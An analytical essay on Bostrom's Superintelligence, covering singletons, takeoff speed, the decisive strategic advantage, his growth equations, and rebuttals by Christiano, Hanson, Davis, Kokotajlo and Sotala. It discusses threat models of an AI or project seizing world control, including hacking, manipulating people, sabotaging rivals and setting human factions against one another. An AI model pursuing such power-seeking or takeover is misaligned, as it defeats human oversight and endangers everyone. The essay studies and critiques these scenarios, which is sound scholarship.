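# Human projects and the decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

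## The 2014 book and the terms it uses

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, and brought out a paperback in 2016. Most of its 352 pages discuss how such machines might come about, which goals they might pursue, and why their makers could lose control of them. In parts of six chapters, Bostrom turns to the makers and asks whether the first group to build a superintelligence could end up ruling the world, and who exactly would be ruling if it did.

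### Bostrom and the aims of the book

In 2014 Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was a professor at Oxford and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks and humanity's long-term prospects. He had worked on superintelligence since he was a student in London. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) proposed a "philosophy of superintelligence" as a new discipline and put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50%. The questions he proposed for the discipline included whether a superintelligence could be programmed in advance to be good and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against it. The 2014 book discusses both at length. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, credits him less with new ideas than with bringing the methods of analytic philosophy to a loose body of thought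 from the margins of academia.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) starts from a comparison with gorillas. Humans dominate other animals because of a few capacities peculiar to the human brain, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. People's one advantage is that they move first. The practical question is whether they can arrange the starting conditions so that humanity survives an intelligence explosion.

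That phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had served in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Bostrom quotes Good's 1965 argument in the opening chapter. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

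Bostrom did not claim that a breakthrough in AI was near. He writes in the preface that his argument does not depend on one being close, or on anyone being able to predict its date, though he thinks it somewhat likely to come this century. He observes that since the 1940s people have often expected human-level machine intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by about a year every year. He concludes only that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, which leaves open how great it is. Since 2014 AI has gone from programs for single tasks to general-purpose models that, by October 2026, hold conversations, write working software and solve mathematical problems that most specialists cannot. Nobody has yet shown a system that meets Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

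### Six terms

The page numbers that follow are those of the 2014 hardback; the paperback's can differ.

On page 22 Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess. The definition leaves open how the intellect is built. In 1997 Bostrom had already allowed for neural networks, large computer networks, enhanced human brains and several other routes. His standard then was slightly different, since the system had to outperform the best living humans in every way, including wisdom and social skills.

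Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strongly superhuman intelligence. What matters for the question of who ends up in power is how long it lasts. In chapter 5, on page 78, Bostrom counts a takeoff as fast if it is over in hours, days or weeks, and as slow if it stretches over many years or decades; a medium one falls between. (In chapter 4, on pages 62 to 64, where he introduces the speeds and sets out a simple growth model, the bands are not quite the same, and a slow takeoff there lasts decades or centuries.)

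A project has a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defines it on page 78, if its technology and other strengths put it far enough ahead to achieve "complete world domination". Throughout the book, a project is the undertaking that builds the superintelligence, including the engineers and whoever directs them. A project could in principle have a decisive strategic advantage and choose not to use it, and Bostrom treats whether it would use the advantage as a separate question.

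If the project used its decisive strategic advantage, the result could be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the global level. In chapter 11, which starts on page 159, Bostrom discusses the contrasting case of a multipolar outcome, in which several powers have comparable capability after superintelligence arrives. He also considers whether a singleton might still form later.

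On pages 127 and 128, Bostrom describes the control problem as the problem of how a project can ensure that the superintelligence it builds does not harm the project's interests, which may differ from everyone else's. Writers now more often use the term "misalignment", meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### Where "singleton" comes from

Bostrom's use of "singleton", which in mathematics means a set with exactly one member, predates his published papers on the subject. In a mailing list reply of 8 September 1998, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain it. He was correcting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who had taken the idea to imply a world without competition. Bostrom answered that a singleton could maintain competition within itself, as savage as it liked.

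Ten weeks later, in a second post of 22 November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition and offered some remarks instead. A singleton need not be a single mind, since it could contain many independent ones. The idea had more to do with global efficiency, and it would rule out, for instance, a wasteful race to colonise space. He wrote that the hypothesis does not specify what the singleton would be efficient for. Its goal might be to let people pursue their own goals without coercion, or any of a large number of others.

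The word "singleton" first appeared in print in the appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), where Bostrom was worried about evolution among digital minds. Such minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be quick. Minds that spent resources on "hobbies", his term for things that people value but that bring no competitive return, would lose ground to minds that did not. A society could tax the other minds to protect the hobbyists, but a society without such a tax would outcompete it. The tax might therefore work only if there were a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which he calls a singleton. He gives a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples.

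The same paper contains an early version of the danger that the 2014 book returns to, although Bostrom does not use the word "singleton" for it. He lists a repressive world government among the ways the future could go badly wrong, and remarks that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. The resulting world might express only the peculiar values of the superintelligence's "owners or designers". He lists a badly programmed superintelligence separately.

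The fullest treatment of the singleton before the book is *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short essay published in a philosophy journal in 2006. It keeps the definition of a singleton as a single decision-making agency at the highest level and adds two powers to it. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

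His examples of a singleton in the essay include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Two others have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures and values together would count as one agency. So would a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopted it that the rest found it in their interest to join. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving everything else alone.

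Bostrom uses one word for all these arrangements because they can all solve global coordination problems. The problems he names are arms races, a race to colonise space, harmful evolutionary pressures and extreme inequality. Under extreme inequality he includes the case in which a single state, elite group or individual obtains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources. Such a group might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that a singleton set up beforehand could have led to a fairer division.

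Bostrom also acknowledged the danger of a singleton. A bad state today may lose its people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or be invaded, and its reformers can look to better societies elsewhere as a model. None of these checks would apply to a bad singleton, which might last for ever if it had good enough surveillance and mind-control technology. Bostrom concluded that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and he thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

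By 2014 "singleton" had a settled meaning, and Bostrom kept the term neutral in the book. On page 83 he explains that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement, or even an alien overlord, as long as it is some form of agency that can solve the major global coordination problems. The term is easy to misread because it sounds like rule by one person. When Bostrom writes that a project might form a singleton, he has not yet said whether one man, a parliament or a machine would be in charge, or whether life under it would be good.

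### The sponsor, the engineers and the AI system

Asking who would be in charge requires looking inside the project. In 2002 Bostrom grouped the owners and the designers in a single phrase. In the book he separates them, which makes three parties.

The sponsor commissions the project and sets its aims. It may be a rich individual, a company, a government, an alliance of governments or, conceivably, humanity as a whole. The engineers write the code, run the tests and, at some point, put the goals into the machine. The AI system is the third party, because a superintelligence would act on its goals with abilities far beyond those of the people who gave it those goals.

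A sponsor who is not also an engineer can control the system only through the people who build it. If a government commissions a superintelligence from a national laboratory, the engineers might build something other than what the ministers ordered, or the system might do something other than what the engineers designed it to do. Bostrom treats these as two separate agency problems, cases in which one party acts for another and may fail to serve it. The first problem sometimes disappears, as in a small private venture where the founder may both pay for the work and write the code.

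Most of humanity belongs to none of the three parties, unless the sponsor is broad enough to include it.

### Where the book deals with human power

Bostrom spreads this material across the chapters listed in the table. The chapters in between deal mainly with the machine's abilities, its likely motives and the technical question of how to give it values.

| Chapter | Pages | What it holds on people and power |
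|---|---|---|
| 5, "Decisive strategic advantage" | 78–90 | Whether one project could outrun the rest, how large the winning project would be, whether governments would notice it and step in, and whether the winner would go on to form a singleton |
| 9, "The control problem" | 127–144 | The sponsor, the engineers and the AI system, and methods of keeping the system in check |
| 10, "Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools" | 145–158 | Kinds of system, from an oracle that only answers questions to a sovereign that acts on its own in the world, and how much power each leaves with its operator |
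| 11, "Multipolar scenarios" | 159–184 | Life with several comparable powers, and whether a singleton could form afterwards, for example by treaty |
| 13, "Choosing the criteria for choosing" | 209–227 | Which goals to give the system, including Yudkowsky's proposal that it act on what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought better |
| 14, "The strategic picture" | 228–254 | Races between projects, the case for collaboration, and the common good principle, a norm that superintelligence be developed only for the benefit of all humanity |

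## Bostrom's case that one project could outrun all others

In chapter 4, Bostrom argues that a machine of roughly human intelligence would probably improve quickly, and faster still once it did most of the work of improving itself. In chapter 5, he argues that such rapid growth could turn a lead of a few months, which is common between rival projects, into a decisive strategic advantage.

### Effort divided by difficulty

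On page 65 Bostrom writes a system's growth as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom has no units for any of these quantities and calls the expression merely qualitative. He uses it to split the question of speed into how hard it would be to improve a machine that had just reached human level and how much effort would go into improving it.

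Improvement usually gets harder once the easy gains are used up. Bostrom sees this in nutrition and education, where most of the big gains have already come. He thinks a machine with human-level intelligence might be different, most obviously because its owners could buy it more hardware. If the program first ran on a personal computer, about a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power, although a program that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up.

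The machine might also have a great deal left to read. Bostrom imagines one that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would have mastered the contents of the Library of Congress. He calls such an unused stock an "overhang". This argument is a weak point in the chapter. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes for one session of researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, a participant asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read.

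The difficulty of improving the algorithms is harder to judge. If a single missing insight had held everybody up, a machine might jump from below human level to far above it as soon as somebody found that insight. Bostrom accepts that the algorithms might instead be very hard to improve, in which case the gains would have to come from hardware and reading.

He is more confident that effort would rise. On page 75 he divides it into the system's work on itself, the project staff's work, and any work by the rest of the world that the project can use, such as the development of faster chips. At first the system would contribute very little. Once it reached human level, its promise would attract money and researchers, so the human contribution would grow. Later the system might contribute more than the staff and the outside world put together, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, every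 gain in the system's ability would also add to the effort behind the next gain.

### Growth before and after the crossover

Box 4 (pages 75 to 77) puts this into equations. Bostrom writes I for the system's intelligence and sets its rate of change, dI/dt, equal to the total effort divided by the recalcitrance.

He starts with a simple case in which recalcitrance stays at a constant level k, and the machine supplies all the effort and spends all its intelligence on improving itself. The equation is then

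dI/dt = I/k

and its solution is I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, as with compound interest, so the machine keeps doubling in the same length of time. Bostrom writes on page 74 that a doubling might take mere seconds in some scenarios if the gains came from software. Growth that depended on building factories would be slower.

His other case starts further back. Suppose that before the crossover people put in a steady amount of effort, c, and the machine's ability doubles every 18 months. Bostrom chose that figure because it roughly matches the historical improvement in computer chips and software combined. If steady effort produces steady doubling, the machine must be getting easier to improve as it grows. Its recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, which gives

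dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

At the crossover the machine's own effort has grown to equal the human effort, so the total has doubled. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

A smarter machine now both contributes more to its own improvement and is easier to improve, so the next doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The following doublings take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Bostrom puts a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months after the crossover, and solving the equation exactly gives 17.97. Without the machine's own contribution, the same increase would need ten doublings of 18 months each, or fifteen years. The equation gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, but Bostrom notes that the pattern would break down before then, as the machine approached the physical limits of information processing.

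The speed-up depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) works out what happens if recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence. Effort and difficulty then grow together, their ratio approaches a constant, and the machine improves linearly, with no explosion. Benthall also mistakenly writes that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom mentions it on pages 66 and 69, and on page 73 he argues that a takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough.

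Bostrom writes on page 77 that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized", and he offers both cases only as illustrations. He does claim that the feedback after the crossover would tend to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he cannot exclude a slow one.

### What holds a leader back

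Bostrom begins chapter 5 with the difficulty that fast growth would not separate one project from the rest if the others could copy each improvement soon after the leader made it. Followers can imitate a leader's ideas, especially where intellectual property protection is weak. A government might also seize the leader's assets, tax them heavily, or break up the company under anti-monopoly law.

On page 79, however, Bostrom argues that the resistance need not keep growing as the lead grows. He compares the followers to racing cyclists. A cyclist close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but one who falls too far back loses that shelter. A project that is far enough behind might no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. The leader might have moved to a more advanced kind of system, whose methods would not work on its rivals' older systems. The leader might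 also have become strong enough to stop leaks from its laboratories or to sabotage the other projects.

The comparison supports Bostrom's case only for a project that is already far ahead. While its lead is small, rivals can still imitate it fully, and Bostrom does not say how large a lead would be enough.

He adds a reason that applies only if the leader is an AI system. Large human organisations lose efficiency as they grow, partly because their staff have their own interests and do not always keep secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so the system could grow without much of this waste and pursue a secret plan for longer. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. In an endnote, however, Bostrom says that an AI system could be especially easy to steal, because it is software that a thief could carry out on a portable drive.

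Bostrom returned to imitation in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that even when a developer publishes an idea freely, others need time and effort to copy and use it, so the developer may have the idea to itself for a while. He also argued that more openness about source code and research could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrived. The size of a lead would then depend partly on what the leading projects chose to publish.

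### Six earlier races

Bostrom estimates how large leads usually are by looking at technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop in the twentieth century. His Table 7 covers ten countries, and on page 80 he gives the gap between the leader and its nearest follower for each technology.

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
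| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of important technology projects. That is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. (The United States did not turn its four years alone with the atomic bomb into world rule, a case that matters for whether a winner would use its advantage.)

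Bostrom warns that the numbers are very approximate, and in an endnote he calls the gaps somewhat arbitrary because they depend on which achievements count as equivalent. For example, his table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, when the Soviet Union first tested a weapon with some fusion reactions. But the 36-month gap is correct only if it is measured to the 1955 test, in which most of the power came from fusion.

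Six races between two governments are also a small sample, and all six technologies needed a lot of new equipment. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be closer to AI because they need little new equipment. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academic researchers published its two most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known both since the early 1970s. Bostrom suggests that large software projects might be an even closer comparison, but their lags are hard to measure because developers release software a piece at a time and rival products rarely do exactly the same things.

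Technological leads have become shorter over the centuries; China once kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom accepts that globalisation and better surveillance might shrink the gaps further, but he doubts they would disappear, since one project will usually have better staff or come across a better idea. If that idea requires a different approach, a rival might need many months to switch to it, even if it could watch the leader closely. Bostrom adds in an endnote that with a very large number of projects, the first two would probably finish close together, but usually only a handful of serious competitors pursue any one goal.

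### A six-month lead

Bostrom then compares the typical lead with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lead is several months, the leader will finish before anyone else starts. He calls it "highly unlikely" (p. 82) that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thinks it highly likely that several projects would be under way together in a slow takeoff, while a medium takeoff could easily go either way.

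Bostrom adds that two projects can be in takeoff together and still end up far apart. Whether any project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how close in ability they finish. He returns to the cyclists, this time with two of them climbing a steep hill. The gap between them widens when the one in front reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

Bostrom's worked example is a medium takeoff lasting a year. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, which he defines as a level vastly above the combined intelligence of present-day humanity. One project starts six months before its nearest rival. It reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom argues that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, with which it could disable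 the other projects and establish a singleton.

Changing the lead and keeping everything else the same shows where the example stops working.

| Lead in months | Follower reaches crossover | Position when the leader finishes at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Month 15 | Follower is three months short of the crossover |
| 4 | Month 13 | Follower is one month short of the crossover |
| 3 | Month 12 | Follower is just reaching the crossover |
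| 2 | Month 11 | Follower is one month past the crossover |
| 1 | Month 10 | Follower is two months past the crossover |

If the leader is less than three months ahead, the follower reaches the crossover before the leader finishes, because the leader needs three months to get from the crossover to strong superintelligence. With a longer lead, the leader finishes before the follower crosses over. The nine months before the crossover make no difference. If they were nine years, the takeoff as a whole would be slow, but a six-month lead that survived those years would still be enough. This is why Bostrom thinks a decisive strategic advantage is a serious possibility even if the takeoff is not fast.

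Five of the six historical gaps are longer than three months, two of them by only a month. If the last stretch took six months instead of three, only the leaders in developing the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and the missile with several warheads would have had enough time.

A follower that has passed the crossover may still be a long way behind. If two projects follow the second equation in Bostrom's Box 4 six months apart, the leader is only about a quarter more capable than the follower when it reaches the crossover. When the leader has grown to a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is at less than four times that level. Even with a gap of one month, the follower would be at about 25 times the crossover level, and the leader would be forty times as capable. The follower would still reach the thousandfold level a month later, so the leader would have to act within that month.

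### What the conclusion rests on

In his worked example, Bostrom assumes that both projects take exactly a year, so the lead stays at six months. Much depends on this assumption, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, found when he tried to extend the argument to gradual takeoffs. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a leading project could maintain its lead by keeping its discoveries to itself. He put the chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

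A few months later he realised that an important step was wrong, and explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that rely only on their own discoveries to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. If most of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everybody can use, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only a little and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

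The same could happen in Bostrom's example during the nine months before the crossover, when most of the effort comes from people. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's session on chapter 5, that if the rest of the world is doing most of the improving in that period, it is probably improving about as fast as the leader. A follower that could draw on the same work might reach the crossover in less than nine months. If a six-month lead shrank to two by then, the follower would cross over before the leader had finished. Kokotajlo still thought a single company would probably have enough of a lead if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

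The argument also depends on the period after the crossover being short. In the notes for chapter 4, Grace set out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and marked his unstated assumptions. One is that recalcitrance does not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Another is that human-level AI is either already close to the crossover or improving fast enough to reach it soon. She did not think the argument held, and she most doubted the second assumption, because a project would have to do more useful work on its own system than everyone else combined, and growing interest in a technology does not usually lead to that. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to the chapter 5 notes, also thought such a jump in productivity unlikely.

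Finally, the leader must be able to use its superior intelligence to gain control over its rivals before they catch up. Bostrom argues in chapter 6 that a superintelligence could excel at hacking, strategy, manipulating people and inventing technology, any of which might help. In the example on pages 82 and 83, he does not estimate how long it would take to disable the other projects. Three months might be far more time than the leader needed, or far too little if its rivals were well-defended states.

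## The case that no single project could pull that far ahead

Bostrom's argument depends on one project getting far enough ahead to control all the others. Several early readers of the book rejected this step. They accepted that machines might one day surpass people at almost everything, but they expected the gains to be spread across many companies and countries.

### A billion dollars and a 10,000-fold gain

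Paul Christiano made the objection in economic terms in Grace's reading group. A new technology is more useful the more widely its owner can apply it, so a small group that invents one usually sells or leases it, and soon the rest of the world has it. A group that kept the technology to itself would still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technical advantage was large enough to make up for its small size. War is a partial exception, because a seller might be arming an enemy. But allies share technology, so Christiano expects at most a handful of rival factions even then.

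So anyone who thinks AI would be different has to explain why. Christiano took Bostrom's main reason to be the possibility of an abrupt jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and he called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

World economic output was about $80 trillion in 2014, and comparing each gain with that figure shows how far it would take such a team.

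| Gain in productivity | What a $1 billion budget would then be worth | Comparison in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | A little over half of the world's military spending |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | Roughly China's economy, or an eighth of world output |
| 80,000-fold | $80 trillion | All of world output |

Christiano's figure therefore errs in Bostrom's favor, and he said that a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest share of the total. But a project with a larger budget needs a smaller gain. A project that spent $100 billion a year would reach $10 trillion with a hundredfold gain, though it would still need more than a thousandfold gain to match today's world output.

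How likely a 10,000-fold gain is depends on which of Bostrom's growth curves is closer to the truth. If ability doubled every 18 months, a 10,000-fold increase would take about twenty years, and the rest of the world would have plenty of time to catch up. Under the second equation in his Box 4, in which the machine contributes to its own improvement, the same increase takes just under 18 months from the crossover, and the step from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold takes less than a day. Christiano's calculation shows how much Bostrom's conclusion depends on that equation, though it does not refute the equation itself.

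Grace added that AI systems could together be more capable than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different people would own the copies and use them for different ends. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. The company that built the system might sell many organisations versions adapted to their goals. Its AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but the copies would be working for much of society.

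A lot therefore depends on whether the leading project sells its system or keeps it. Grace expected one choice to look obviously better when the time came. She imagined a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have thought the invention would speed up all further progress, but would probably still have been wrong to hide it in the hope of seizing power.

### Thousands of modules

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, objected to Bostrom's picture of intelligence. In a 2008 debate, he and Yudkowsky had used the word "foom" for a single system's sudden rise to overwhelming power. In "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that machines will probably become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but he finds it hard to believe in a "local explosion". In that scenario, one project with a tiny fraction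 of the world's resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools, and within weeks the machine could easily take over the world.

To pull that far ahead, the project would have to improve software faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but it does so for the project's rivals too. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the money from selling them, which it needs to grow.

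Hanson also doubts that a project could find a shortcut. In his view, a brain or a capable computer program consists of a great many modules, each good at something in particular, and a system that innovates well across a wide range of subjects probably needs thousands of good ones. Improving so many would be too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets. He does not expect one brilliant design to be enough either, since he never saw one reasonable overall architecture do hugely better than another. He thinks most progress in software comes only once hardware is cheap enough.

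Hanson compares the lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000. Someone who knew that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry for himself and ordering the town to bow down. But industry took thousands of inventions, in thousands of places. Hanson made a similar comparison with modern firms in a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation. He noted that Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

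Hanson's account has aged badly in one respect. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", as programmers slowly added and improved modules. The general-purpose models of the 2020s acquired many skills from the same training process, and larger versions improved at writing, programming and mathematics together, so a broad advance by one project is easier to imagine now than it was in 2014. But several companies built such models within a short time of one another, and all of them needed enormous amounts of hardware, which is much closer to what Hanson expected than to a local explosion.

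Hanson is too hard on the book. He wrote that Bostrom gives no argument for expecting a local explosion, and in a later post on Overcoming Bias that the book "basically just assumes the scenario". Bostrom does argue for a quick takeoff in chapter 4, and he allows for takeoffs that last months, while Hanson writes mostly about ones that last weeks. Hanson's case is stronger for the period before the crossover, when the rest of the world would be improving too, as Grace also noted. Hanson did think that brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, could bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works is of little use.

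Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questions the equations in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of the book. He objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Processing speed and memory are such quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Davis expects Bostrom to reply that this is only a simplification, but argues that the case for a quick takeoff is significantly weaker without it.

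One of Davis's examples weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Davis writes that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. He is right, so speed alone would not make a machine a deeper thinker. But speed would matter in a race between projects, because a machine that did ten months of a rival's research in one month would turn a small lead into a large one.

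Davis's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a machine's power need not grow in proportion to its intelligence. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. If so, the leader in Bostrom's example would be far ahead in intelligence but still have to face well-armed governments.

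### Winning without outproducing the world

In the discussion under Christiano's reply, a participant called diegocaleiro argued that a project need not produce more than the rest of the world to dominate it. The project might only need to overpower the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, which account for a much smaller share of the economy. It might also steal what others produced, or damage their ability to cooperate, as the Italian mafia has done by infiltrating the police.

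Christiano doubted that a project could pull ahead by theft, which works only if the project is better at stealing than the rest of the world. He thought AI was more suited to productive work than to war, which also needs soldiers and equipment. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by governments than to plunder the world unpunished. He did concede one route to a large lead. If AI research suddenly went from a minor activity to the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, and he thought clearer public discussion could make it much less likely.

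Another participant cited the conquests of Mexico and Peru, in each of which a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had brought diseases, taken rulers hostage and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo joined the thread years later and argued that the comparison holds despite these allies, since an AI could also set human factions against one another and advise one of them. The example shows that a small party can conquer a much larger economy, but it is weaker evidence about how large a technological lead is needed, because so much depended on disease and local politics.

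In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo looked for better evidence in military history, using the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means about a 90% chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He says he is not a historian, and nobody can test the ratings. But if a thirty-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead would be three years at 10 times that pace and about four months at 100 times.

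Kokotajlo also answered the claim that the leader must innovate faster than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that others publish. A project therefore needs only more secrets than any other project to be ahead, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also did not expect a coalition of followers to pool their research easily, since he thinks progress in AI depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

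This is the argument in which Kokotajlo later found the mistake about leads in ideas and leads in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. Yet Kokotajlo estimates that the lead required at ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution is three years. To keep its three-year lead, the leader would need ten times as many secret ideas. In his review of the essay, he compared this to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

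The same review records that the two sides were closer than they had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of other countries and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He denied it only for smaller bodies such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He pictured a company capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and some foul play, rather than fighting the United States. On this view, a project's own budget matters less than Christiano's calculation implies.

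Kaj Sotala weakens the requirement further in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a summary of a longer chapter. He argues that a system can be dangerous without being superintelligent if it has what he calls crucial capabilities, such as skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. This partly answers Davis, because even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine may excel in the few that matter. How much skill is enough depends on the defences. For instance, a given ability to attack with diseases is less dangerous to a world that is good at stopping them.

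Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage worldwide with ten million or more deaths. He says a system with rivals might act early, despite a poor chance of success, because its chances would be worse if it waited. According to the publisher's abstract of his chapter, such capabilities could appear anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence.

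Sotala's argument implies that a disaster would require a smaller advantage, but it does not support Bostrom's claim about who would rule. Whoever has a major strategic advantage can do terrible harm without being able to govern anyone. By Sotala's definition, the leaders of the large nuclear powers already have one, and none of them rules the world. A company that could cripple its rivals' computers might also provoke every government to act against it.

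### Is AI research speeding itself up?

If the objections are right, leading developers should stay fairly close together, and so far they have. Several companies sell frontier models of comparable ability, none is years ahead, and some developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to run. Bostrom's argument, however, is mainly about what happens after the crossover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) gives the best available estimate of how near that point is.

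They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Better algorithms make a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. They multiply three quantities:

Return to research × gain in research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the product is greater than one, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is less than one, each improvement is smaller than the last and the effect fades.

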